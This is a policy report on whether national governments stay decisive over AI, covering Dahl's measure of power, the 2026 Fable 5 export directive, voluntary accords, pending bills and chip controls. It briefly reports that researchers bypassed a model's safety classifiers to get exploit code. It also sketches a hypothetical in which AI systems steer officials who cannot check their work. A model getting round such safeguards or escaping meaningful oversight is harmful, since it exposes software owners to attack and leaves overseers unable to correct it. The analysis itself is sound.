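# Whether national governments stay decisive during and after a transition to transformative AI

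## The transition to transformative AI and what makes a government decisive

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has built it yet, but many leaders of the companies closest to doing so expect even more capable AI within years. National governments tax human earnings, field human soldiers and enforce their rules through human officials. Companies obey governments partly because they need workers, courts and customers inside some country's borders. AI may soon do most of the work that these sources of power depend on. During and after that change, governments might still decide which AI systems get built, who may use them, who receives the income and who commands the weapons, or those decisions might pass to AI companies or to AI systems.

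People who disagree about whether governments will stay decisive often mean different things by power. For example, a minister may be able to shut down a data center within an hour, even though every hospital in the country depends on the systems running there. One observer might consider the minister strong because she can shut it down, while another might consider her helpless because doing so would cut off systems the hospitals need.

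### The main terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave three more concrete ways for AI to qualify. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition. The third matters for governments in particular, because a state could acquire transformative surveillance well before any machine replaced its scientists.

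"Transformative AI" sets a higher bar than it sounds. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that readers kept taking it to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", which is a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. It is less clear how anyone would recognize a comparable change while living through it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what the comparison requires. The transition is easier to date by the work that AI does than by the size of its effects.

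Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI could be transformative without being general, and Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" to allow for that.

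A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do today. Its main physical input is compute, the processing power that specialized chips provide for training and running models. The compute behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected by MacAskill and Moorhouse. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs only on the company's own machines, but it has no comparable way to recall parameters that thousands of people have copied.

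### Three periods

It helps to split the transition into stages by how much of the work AI does, because a government could be strong at one stage and weak at the next.

The run-up lasts until AI does most AI research, which it does not yet do, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, cites both reports. The companies benefit from looking advanced, so the reported levels deserve some doubt, but the upward trend is harder to dismiss.

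Private investment in AI also far exceeds government spending in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. The comparison leaves out defense spending, sets research against all kinds of investment, and covers different years, but no plausible correction would close a gap of about thirty to one. Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that it was plausible that private spending on advanced AI already exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

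An intelligence explosion may follow, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does most AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea by 1968 (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, *The Digital Gorilla*, 2026). Only a few thousand people now do frontier AI research. Once AI systems can do their jobs, a company can run many copies in parallel, which adds the equivalent of millions of researchers. These AI researchers build better successors, which enlarge the effective workforce again, and the cycle repeats. Chan and colleagues think this could compress years of AI progress into months or less, and that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation.

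Researchers seriously disagree about how sharply AI progress could accelerate. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that runaway growth, meaning growth that would become infinite in a finite time, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. It requires the generation time, which is the time one round of the feedback loop takes, to shrink rapidly toward zero. If each round still takes a few months of training and testing, progress can be faster than exponential without running away in this sense. The generation time is also roughly how long government officials have to react to one model before the next replaces it.

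Even a mild acceleration would strain governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. Human deliberation and official calendars would not speed up to match. They cite the American drug regulator, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. During an acceleration, a two-week notice period that is harmless in ordinary times could take up a large part of an AI model's useful life. A small lead might also grow in that period into a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to prevail over all rivals combined.

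The next stage is the automated economy, in which AI does most work, including most of what civil servants, soldiers and tax inspectors do now. The world could also reach this stage slowly, without an explosion.

Forecasts of when any of this will happen differ by decades. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says he reached this view reluctantly. In the survey that Karnofsky considered most useful in 2016, leading researchers estimated when AI would be able to do most human professions. Their median answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2024 and a 90 percent chance by some point in the following two centuries, though Karnofsky suspected that most of them had answered off the cuff. Claims about what governments will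 be able to do are therefore safer if they name a period rather than a year.

### The counterfactual test

A government is decisive over an outcome if the outcome would have differed had the government chosen otherwise. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, nobody credits him with power over traffic. A policeman who turns a stream of cars that would have gone straight ahead does have it. Dahl wrote the difference as a subtraction:

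M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w)

Here A is the actor, w the action, x the response and M the amount of power. Suppose the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he stays silent. His power over that vote through a televised appeal is 0.3.

Subtracting what would have happened anyway catches mistakes that are easy to miss in the record alone. Dahl worried about a "chameleon" senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. His voting record makes him look like the most influential member of the chamber, though he has changed nothing. A government that writes into law whatever frontier companies had already decided to do would look influential for the same reason. A good result doesn't prove that a government was decisive either, since its AI companies may simply happen to do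 what it wants. Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* discusses the proposal to distinguish power from luck, which lets some people get what they want without trying.

Dahl's measure of power can also be negative. In his example, a father's request that his son mow the lawn reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. Similarly, a government whose clumsy conditions drive a project abroad has affected the outcome, but one would hardly say it was in charge. Dahl also found no satisfying way to combine power over different people and different responses into a single scale, so we can't answer whether governments are decisive without specifying what they are decisive over.

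The test should count only choices that officials could carry out and whose consequences they would be willing to accept. If it counted every physically possible order, any nuclear-armed state would be decisive over the AI industry, because it could destroy the industry by starting a war. Applying the test therefore requires distinguishing what a government has the authority to do from what it is able to do.

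### Authority, capacity and whose power it is

Legal authority is what the law permits a government to do, and state capacity is its practical ability to carry out its decisions. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) draws a related distinction between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a state's elite can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. Mann uses the Red Queen to illustrate despotic power without infrastructural power. She can have anyone at hand beheaded on a whim, but her subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern democracy, by contrast, cannot seize a citizen's property on a whim, but it taxes income at source almost everywhere within its borders, which states before about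 1850 could not do.

Infrastructural power is close to what we mean here by state capacity. Despotic power is the power to act without negotiation, so it differs from legal authority, which can be sweeping even when a parliament grants it through negotiation. Mann uses these two dimensions to distinguish four types of state. Feudal states are low on both, imperial states are high only on despotic power, and authoritarian states are high on both. Bureaucratic states are high only on infrastructural power, and Mann placed today's capitalist democracies near this type. A bureaucratic state has a great capacity to organize but cannot set its own goals, which come from outside groups such as voters and financiers. Expanding its AI powers could therefore serve whoever is best at supplying those goals. *Mann, war, and cyberspace (2018)* argues that in the United States infrastructural power runs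 both ways between the state and firms, and that in wartime it can be used for despotic ends.

Mann's history is a reason for caution about concluding from the private lead in AI that states have already lost. He found virtually no technique of power that belongs necessarily to the state or to society outside it. Mesopotamian scribes developed writing inside the state's temple-storehouses, but by the time of alphabets and parchment the main pioneers were traders and village priests. The Soviet Union, in turn, took over methods of communication and accounting that capitalist firms had pioneered. A state could adopt AI in the same way. But writing took roughly two thousand years to pass out of the state's control, and a government that has to absorb a technique while AI development is accelerating may have months.

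The "government" whose power is at issue can mean the state, a set of institutions that outlasts any cabinet. It can also mean the leaders who currently run those institutions or, loosely, the citizens they are supposed to act for. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat People and State as separate actors, alongside Enterprises and AI systems, and this separation is useful even if one doubts that AI is an actor. A president who uses AI to bypass the courts and the civil service takes power from the state's institutions, and perhaps from citizens too. We can apply the counterfactual test to each of these separately, by asking whether the outcome would have differed had the legislature, the president or the voters chosen otherwise.

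### Blocking, steering and lasting power

Blocking power is a government's ability to stop an AI model or project. Steering power is its ability to decide what is built, for whom and under what conditions. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker describes a formal definition of power as the ability to restrict outcomes. On that definition the two differ only in degree, because blocking rules out one outcome and steering rules out all but the one the government wants. A government that could veto every other outcome would therefore be steering, but in practice a developer has countless designs to choose from, and officials can veto only the ones they find out about.

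Lasting power is blocking or steering power that survives once AI does most work, including government work. It is measured by the same subtraction, applied to the automated economy instead of today's. Mann's theory implies that a government's present strength is a poor guide to its lasting power. He traced the state's independence to society's need for its personnel to keep order, defend the territory, maintain communications, and redistribute resources. Companies and churches could not do these jobs without reorganizing themselves, so they had to leave them to the state and accept some loss of control over it. If AI systems do these jobs, society will still need the work but may no longer need those people. Some researchers worry more broadly that humans will lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing human work, which they call gradual disempowerment.

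### Three invented cases

Suppose a mid-sized country's hospitals, banks and tax office all run on one foreign company's model, and its communications ministry has the legal authority and the engineers to cut the model off. If the model shuts down in 95 of 100 cases when the ministry gives the order and in 5 of 100 when it does not, the difference is 0.9, and the ministry has strong blocking power. The ministry would also like a replacement that keeps patient records inside the country. No domestic firm can build one, and the chance that a foreign firm will offer one is one in ten whether or not the ministry asks, so the difference is zero. In a similar military example from Mann, Britain's expedition to the Falklands could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have punished it again, but could not provide the islands with a political future.

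The ministry could also use its veto to win concessions, by threatening to cut the model off unless the company changes it. The ministry would then influence what the model does as well as whether it runs. This will sometimes work, if the company values the market and believes the threat, and if the ministry can withstand a shutdown and tell whether the company has complied. Governments do sometimes punish companies they depend on. Segal recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while US forces were using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran. In the invented country, however, the threat weakens with time. During the run-up, a shutdown means a week of slow paperwork, but in the automated economy it means that surgery stops, so no minister would order one even though the ministry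 still has the authority. This government therefore decides whether the model runs today, but not what its people get instead, and it is doubtful that it will decide either in twenty years.

The next state goes further and owns its AI project outright. It appoints the director, pays for the compute and can cancel the project. But AI systems do the research, and no official can check it. Every month the systems propose a plan and the minister signs it. Dahl described a company president whose announcements are always obeyed at once. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. The minister is in the same position, and an observer can't judge his power from his signatures because he has only ever signed what the systems recommended.

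The systems may still be honest and competent, and the country may do very well. In that case the government is getting what it wants by luck, in the sense that Lukes and Haglund discuss, and it could not tell if the luck ran out. Ministers have never been able to check the physics of a reactor themselves, but they could hire a second physicist with a separate career and no reason to protect the first. This state's steering power depends on having an equivalent who can tell whether an order from the minister actually changed the work. That could be an independent team or a different AI system that officials have grounds to trust. Without one, ownership gives the state full legal authority over the project and very little capacity to direct it. The minister can block the project by cancelling it at any time, but he has no means of knowing when he should. The government therefore stays decisive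 over who owns the project and whether it continues, but nobody can show that it is decisive over what the project produces.

In the last case, a state controls everything. Its ruler has AI systems for policing, tax collection, administration and war, and can test them well enough to know that they obey. Elections continue but change nothing. This is an extreme form of Mann's authoritarian type, beyond any of his historical examples. He thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some reach in exchange for despotic power, and neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as participatory Britain did. Ignoring their people weakened rulers who needed millions of them to work and fight, but it might weaken a ruler much less if AI systems did the working and fighting.

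This government is decisive by all three tests, because it can block, it can steer, and it keeps both powers after AI does most work. But no outcome that matters would have differed had its voters chosen otherwise. The same is true of the courts and the legislature, so "the state stays decisive" is misleading if it means the institutions and not the man at the top. His own position depends on checking that the systems obey him. If he grew tired of running those checks and left them to the systems themselves, he would be in the same situation as the minister with the state-owned project, and his citizens would have gained nothing.

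## Regulating the release and use of AI models

Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of it. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on its own servers or on machines it rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users' software sends prompts to these machines over the internet and receives only the answers. The company can therefore cut off all these users at once by refusing their requests, and a government that can compel the company can make it do so.

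How much a government can compel an AI company to do depends on what the company has inside the country. Officials can prosecute staff, inspect or seize servers, and ban sales to local customers. The United States can do all of this to Anthropic and OpenAI, while most other governments can only threaten to ban sales.

Governments can use this power over companies to regulate models in a few ways. They can test a model before release, which gives officials information about it but does not by itself prevent release. They can require a license, which makes release illegal until a regulator approves it, so the company bears the consequences of any delay. They can order a recall after release, which is harder because customers have by then built the model into their products. Or they can fine a company for breaking a rule, which deters only if the fine exceeds what the company earns by breaking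 it.

### The Fable 5 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

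Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company told senior officials it was concerned that the bypass gave access to the model's full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them.

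At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, it needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

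Commerce acted under export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Its regulations also let officials send a single company a private "is informed" letter, saying that it now needs a license for something that didn't require one before. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

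The letter could cover people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a company lets a Canadian engineer read controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada.

A conversation with Fable 5 probably does not release technology in this sense, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that users might distill the model by training their own model on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back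 from it to source code. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide. If so, the legal theory behind the controls remains untested, and a future secretary could use it again.

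Anthropic complied but objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models on this standard would halt new releases across the industry. Its later tests gave the objection some support, since every model it tried could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but Amazon took part in the review and could have contradicted it.

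The best defense of the government is that it had to act before it had the facts. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney argues for stopping the possible export first and debating the technical merits later. That is sensible when wrongly allowing an export can't be undone, but it justifies a pause only for as long as the checking takes. Checking whether older models could do the same thing should take a few days, and the suspension lasted 19.

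On June 26 Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

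### Blocking and steering in the June case

The directive is a very clear case of blocking power under the counterfactual test. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier and did not want to withdraw them, so the chance of a worldwide shutdown that Friday would have been close to zero without the letter. The shutdown happened within five hours of it. Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied the same evening, even though the government's legal theory was contested and its evidence, by Anthropic's account, was thin.

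Commerce demanded a ban on foreigners, but its demand led to everyone losing access to Fable 5, including American companies that were using it to find flaws in their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* shows why it was hard to block only foreigners. Companies had built the model into sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, so a request might come from a program acting for a team of several nationalities.

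The record on steering power is more mixed. For two weeks the government decided who could use Mythos 5. The June 26 letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, allowed Anthropic to serve the entities listed in an annex and their foreign staff. The conditions of use also changed, since Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter. Fortune (2026) reports Lutnick's claim that two weeks of joint work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests.

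It is harder to tell how much of this the government caused. Anthropic would probably have patched a published bypass anyway, because it had said at launch that it expected to find and fix them. It describes its promises as partly work it was already doing with officials and partly new proposals of its own. A government's acceptance of a company's proposals doesn't show that it influenced them, just as Dahl's chameleon senator doesn't show influence by voting with a majority he did nothing to create. The technical change Anthropic reported was a new filter around the same model, so there is little sign that Washington affected what the company builds.

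OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the government can steer developers. On June 26 the company announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing the new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this preview as mandated, while OpenAI presented it as a voluntary, short-term step. A rival had lost its best product in an evening two weeks earlier, so the difference between a request and a mandate was probably small. A government that has shown it can block a model can gain some power to steer other releases, at least their timing and audience.

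### Rules that depend on consent

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had taken a gentler approach in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order sets no penalty for developers who decline.

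Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce still imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. The two are legally compatible because the order leaves agencies' existing powers alone, including those under export law. A company can therefore follow the voluntary process in full, and Commerce can still block its model by sending a letter that requires a license.

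The White House Accord of late September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls that track what their models can do, internal teams to run the controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that his officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines for some of these promises. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date.

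Each company hires its own auditor and draws the committee from its own board. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise, but the Accord gives the government no way to penalize it. A company that already has a safety team can also meet some of its commitments without changing anything, which makes the Accord's effect difficult to measure even if every signatory complies.

On October 4 Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until the first half of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force began by telling AI companies to report incidents. MeriTalk reports that Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". The Force is considering mandatory reporting, but for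 now its job is to coordinate and recommend. To impose a reporting duty with penalties, the government would need a new law or would have to stretch an existing power, as Commerce did with export controls.

### The European Union and the bills in Congress

The European Union already has binding powers over models that companies sell there. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model, withdraw it or order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

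This is close to the power Anthropic asked for in its June statement, to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its weakness is that a Commission recall would remove a model only from the EU, and an American company could go on serving everyone else. The American directive removed Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic has its staff and head office in the United States. An American company could also leave the European market, in which case the Commission would have blocked the model without influencing it.

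Several bills in Congress would give American officials powers specific to AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to July 23. The act would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Its strongest provision is an emergency order that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model if the secretary found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

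The AI Kill Switch Act, also of July 23, is narrower. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a technical means of shutting them down, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The June case suggests that companies can already switch off a model they serve from their own machines. The requirement would matter more for systems that customers run elsewhere, or for AI agents, which carry out tasks on other people's computers. Another bill, the American AI Security Act, dates from September 18. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that it too would make requirements mandatory where the June order relies on consent.

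None of the three was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December 1 his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The first version would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, while hers would override only those weaker than the federal rules. Her version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

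The midterm elections of November 3 made such a law more likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, who has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax, could veto them. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so any statute before 2029 will need either his signature or the votes of a substantial number of Republicans. The most forceful power the federal government has used on a model so far is one that Congress wrote for other goods.

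### Whether controlling deployment controls AI

These measures all rely on the argument that governments can control AI by controlling its deployment. That is true only if officials can tell which models to stop and are willing to accept the losses from stopping them. It also requires that models are harmless until they are deployed, and that every deployment goes through a company the government can compel.

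The June case reflects poorly on officials' judgment. By Anthropic's account, the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. After the recall, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards again and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department, which had sent the letter, therefore had people who could assess the risk, and it either didn't ask them first or overruled them. Clearer procedures could fix this, and the classified tests under the June order may help, but a government with no such testers would have a worse problem.

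Recalling a model has caused little disruption so far. Fable 5 had been public for three days when customers lost access, and they could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. Recalling a model that a country's hospitals had relied on for years would be harder, and nobody has yet done it. Requiring a license before release would avoid part of this difficulty, because officials could block a model before anyone depended on it.

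Models that a company uses only internally are a more basic problem, because they can do a great deal before anyone deploys them. MeriTalk, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, which did not require releasing a model. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside the companies, where AI systems already do part of the research. Fable 5 launched with deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI, so a rule about releases would have applied to a model less capable at AI research than the one the company could keep for its own staff.

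Current rules mostly do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The testing window in the June order counts back from a planned release. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the market, and its recitals exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The theory of deemed exports is stronger for internal use than for use by the public, because an employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, as Harvard Law Review's essay concedes. Commerce could therefore keep foreign researchers away from an internal model, which would hurt a company that employs many of them, but American researchers could continue their work and the model could stay in use.

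The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would close this gap in law, since it covers internal use and development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would go further by pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Both powers depend on officials knowing what to stop. Public releases make the news, but officials learn of an internal model from the company, an employee who talks, or an accident. Trahan's proposed disclosures on AI that builds AI might therefore matter more than the emergency power, because without them the secretary would rarely know when to use it.

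### How long a ban delays a capability

Deployment controls can't contain open-weight models once they are published, because nobody can recall the copies. A ban on a closed model can still be useful because open models tend to reach the same level of capability later, and the ban is more useful when that lag is longer.

Suppose the lag is four months, or about 122 days. A company releases a closed model with a dangerous capability on June 9, and officials ban it three days later. By October 9 an open-weight model can do the same thing. If the ban starts *s* days after release and lasts *B* days, and the open equivalent arrives *L* days after release, then the public goes without the capability for

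delay = min(*B*, *L* − *s*)

days, or for none at all if the open model is already there when the ban starts. A 19-day ban, as long as the Fable 5 suspension, delays the capability by 19 days. A permanent ban delays it by 119 days, and so does a ban of any length beyond that. If open models trailed by a full year, a permanent ban would gain 362 days. Past a certain point, then, the lag sets the limit and the government's resolve adds nothing.

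The government apparently didn't delay access to the behavior in the Amazon report for anyone looking for it. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit as well as Fable 5 did. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. The government may still have delayed access to other capabilities that only Fable 5 had.

The calculation assumes that the ban doesn't change the lag, but it may. Some open developers seem to catch up partly by distilling closed models, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek of doing. They couldn't train on the answers of a model that had been taken off the market, and this could lengthen the lag. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that a ban also gives other countries a reason to build models that Washington can't withdraw. Those efforts would shorten the lag over time.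 A rival's closed model could also end the delay well before October, unless officials banned that one too.

The usefulness of a 119-day delay depends on what people do with it. It could help a lot against cyberattacks, because the operators of power grids and banks can use the restricted model during that time to find and repair their own vulnerabilities, which was the purpose of releasing Mythos 5 to selected partners. Attackers then find fewer vulnerabilities when the open equivalent arrives. The delay is less useful against a danger that can't be patched, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the world is about as exposed when the delay ends as when it began.

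If an intelligence explosion sped up AI research so much that companies made as much progress in a four-month release lag as they now make in years, their best internal models could be far more capable than anything the public had, whether or not officials banned a release. A ban on deployment would then apply to models that the company had long since replaced internally.

After an open-weight model is published, a government can still ban cloud providers and businesses on its territory from running it. Such a ban would end most law-abiding use and make large-scale use difficult to hide. It would not affect a hostile group abroad with its own servers. The only way to stop such a group would have been to keep it from getting enough chips.

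## Controlling chips, data centers and electricity

A copied model can't do anything until someone runs it on chips, so a government that can't recall the copies may still influence who has the hardware to run them. Developers need far more of this hardware to train a model than to run a copy.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. Besides compute, a developer needs data and algorithms, which are both information. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and it can't work on one company's calculation while it is working on another's. Whoever holds it can stop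 others from using it, which Sastry and colleagues call excludability.

Large amounts of compute are also detectable. Training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, in data centers as large as several football fields. The kind of data center that trained GPT-4 probably has a capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate only about 140 that large existed in 2023. Compute can also be measured, because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, TSMC manufactured the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center processors. Pressure on these three companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply of these chips.

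A government can control hardware without knowing what it is being used for. A satellite image can show a data center but not the models inside it, so officials would need the operator to tell them what it runs. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at a specialized task with much less compute than frontier systems use. Controlling chips would do little to stop a small biological model like that.

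A government can block AI development by withholding chips. It could also steer development by giving chips to projects it favors or by building a joint project with other countries. In 2025 and 2026, the US government used its control over chips almost entirely to withhold them.

### Chipmaking tools

The earliest point of control is the machinery that makes chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, are the hardest part of manufacturing to replace. The most advanced type took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

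ASML is Dutch, so American controls on it depend on either the Dutch government's agreement or the reach of US law abroad. The Match Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have attached to the annual defense bill, would use both. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign toolmakers directly. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML from servicing some machines already in China. The current draft would allow that servicing with American permission, which would give Washington some control over machines that have already been sold. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so the policy is expensive for an ally.

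Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, argues against the bills. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost business. He fears the same will happen with chips, and says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

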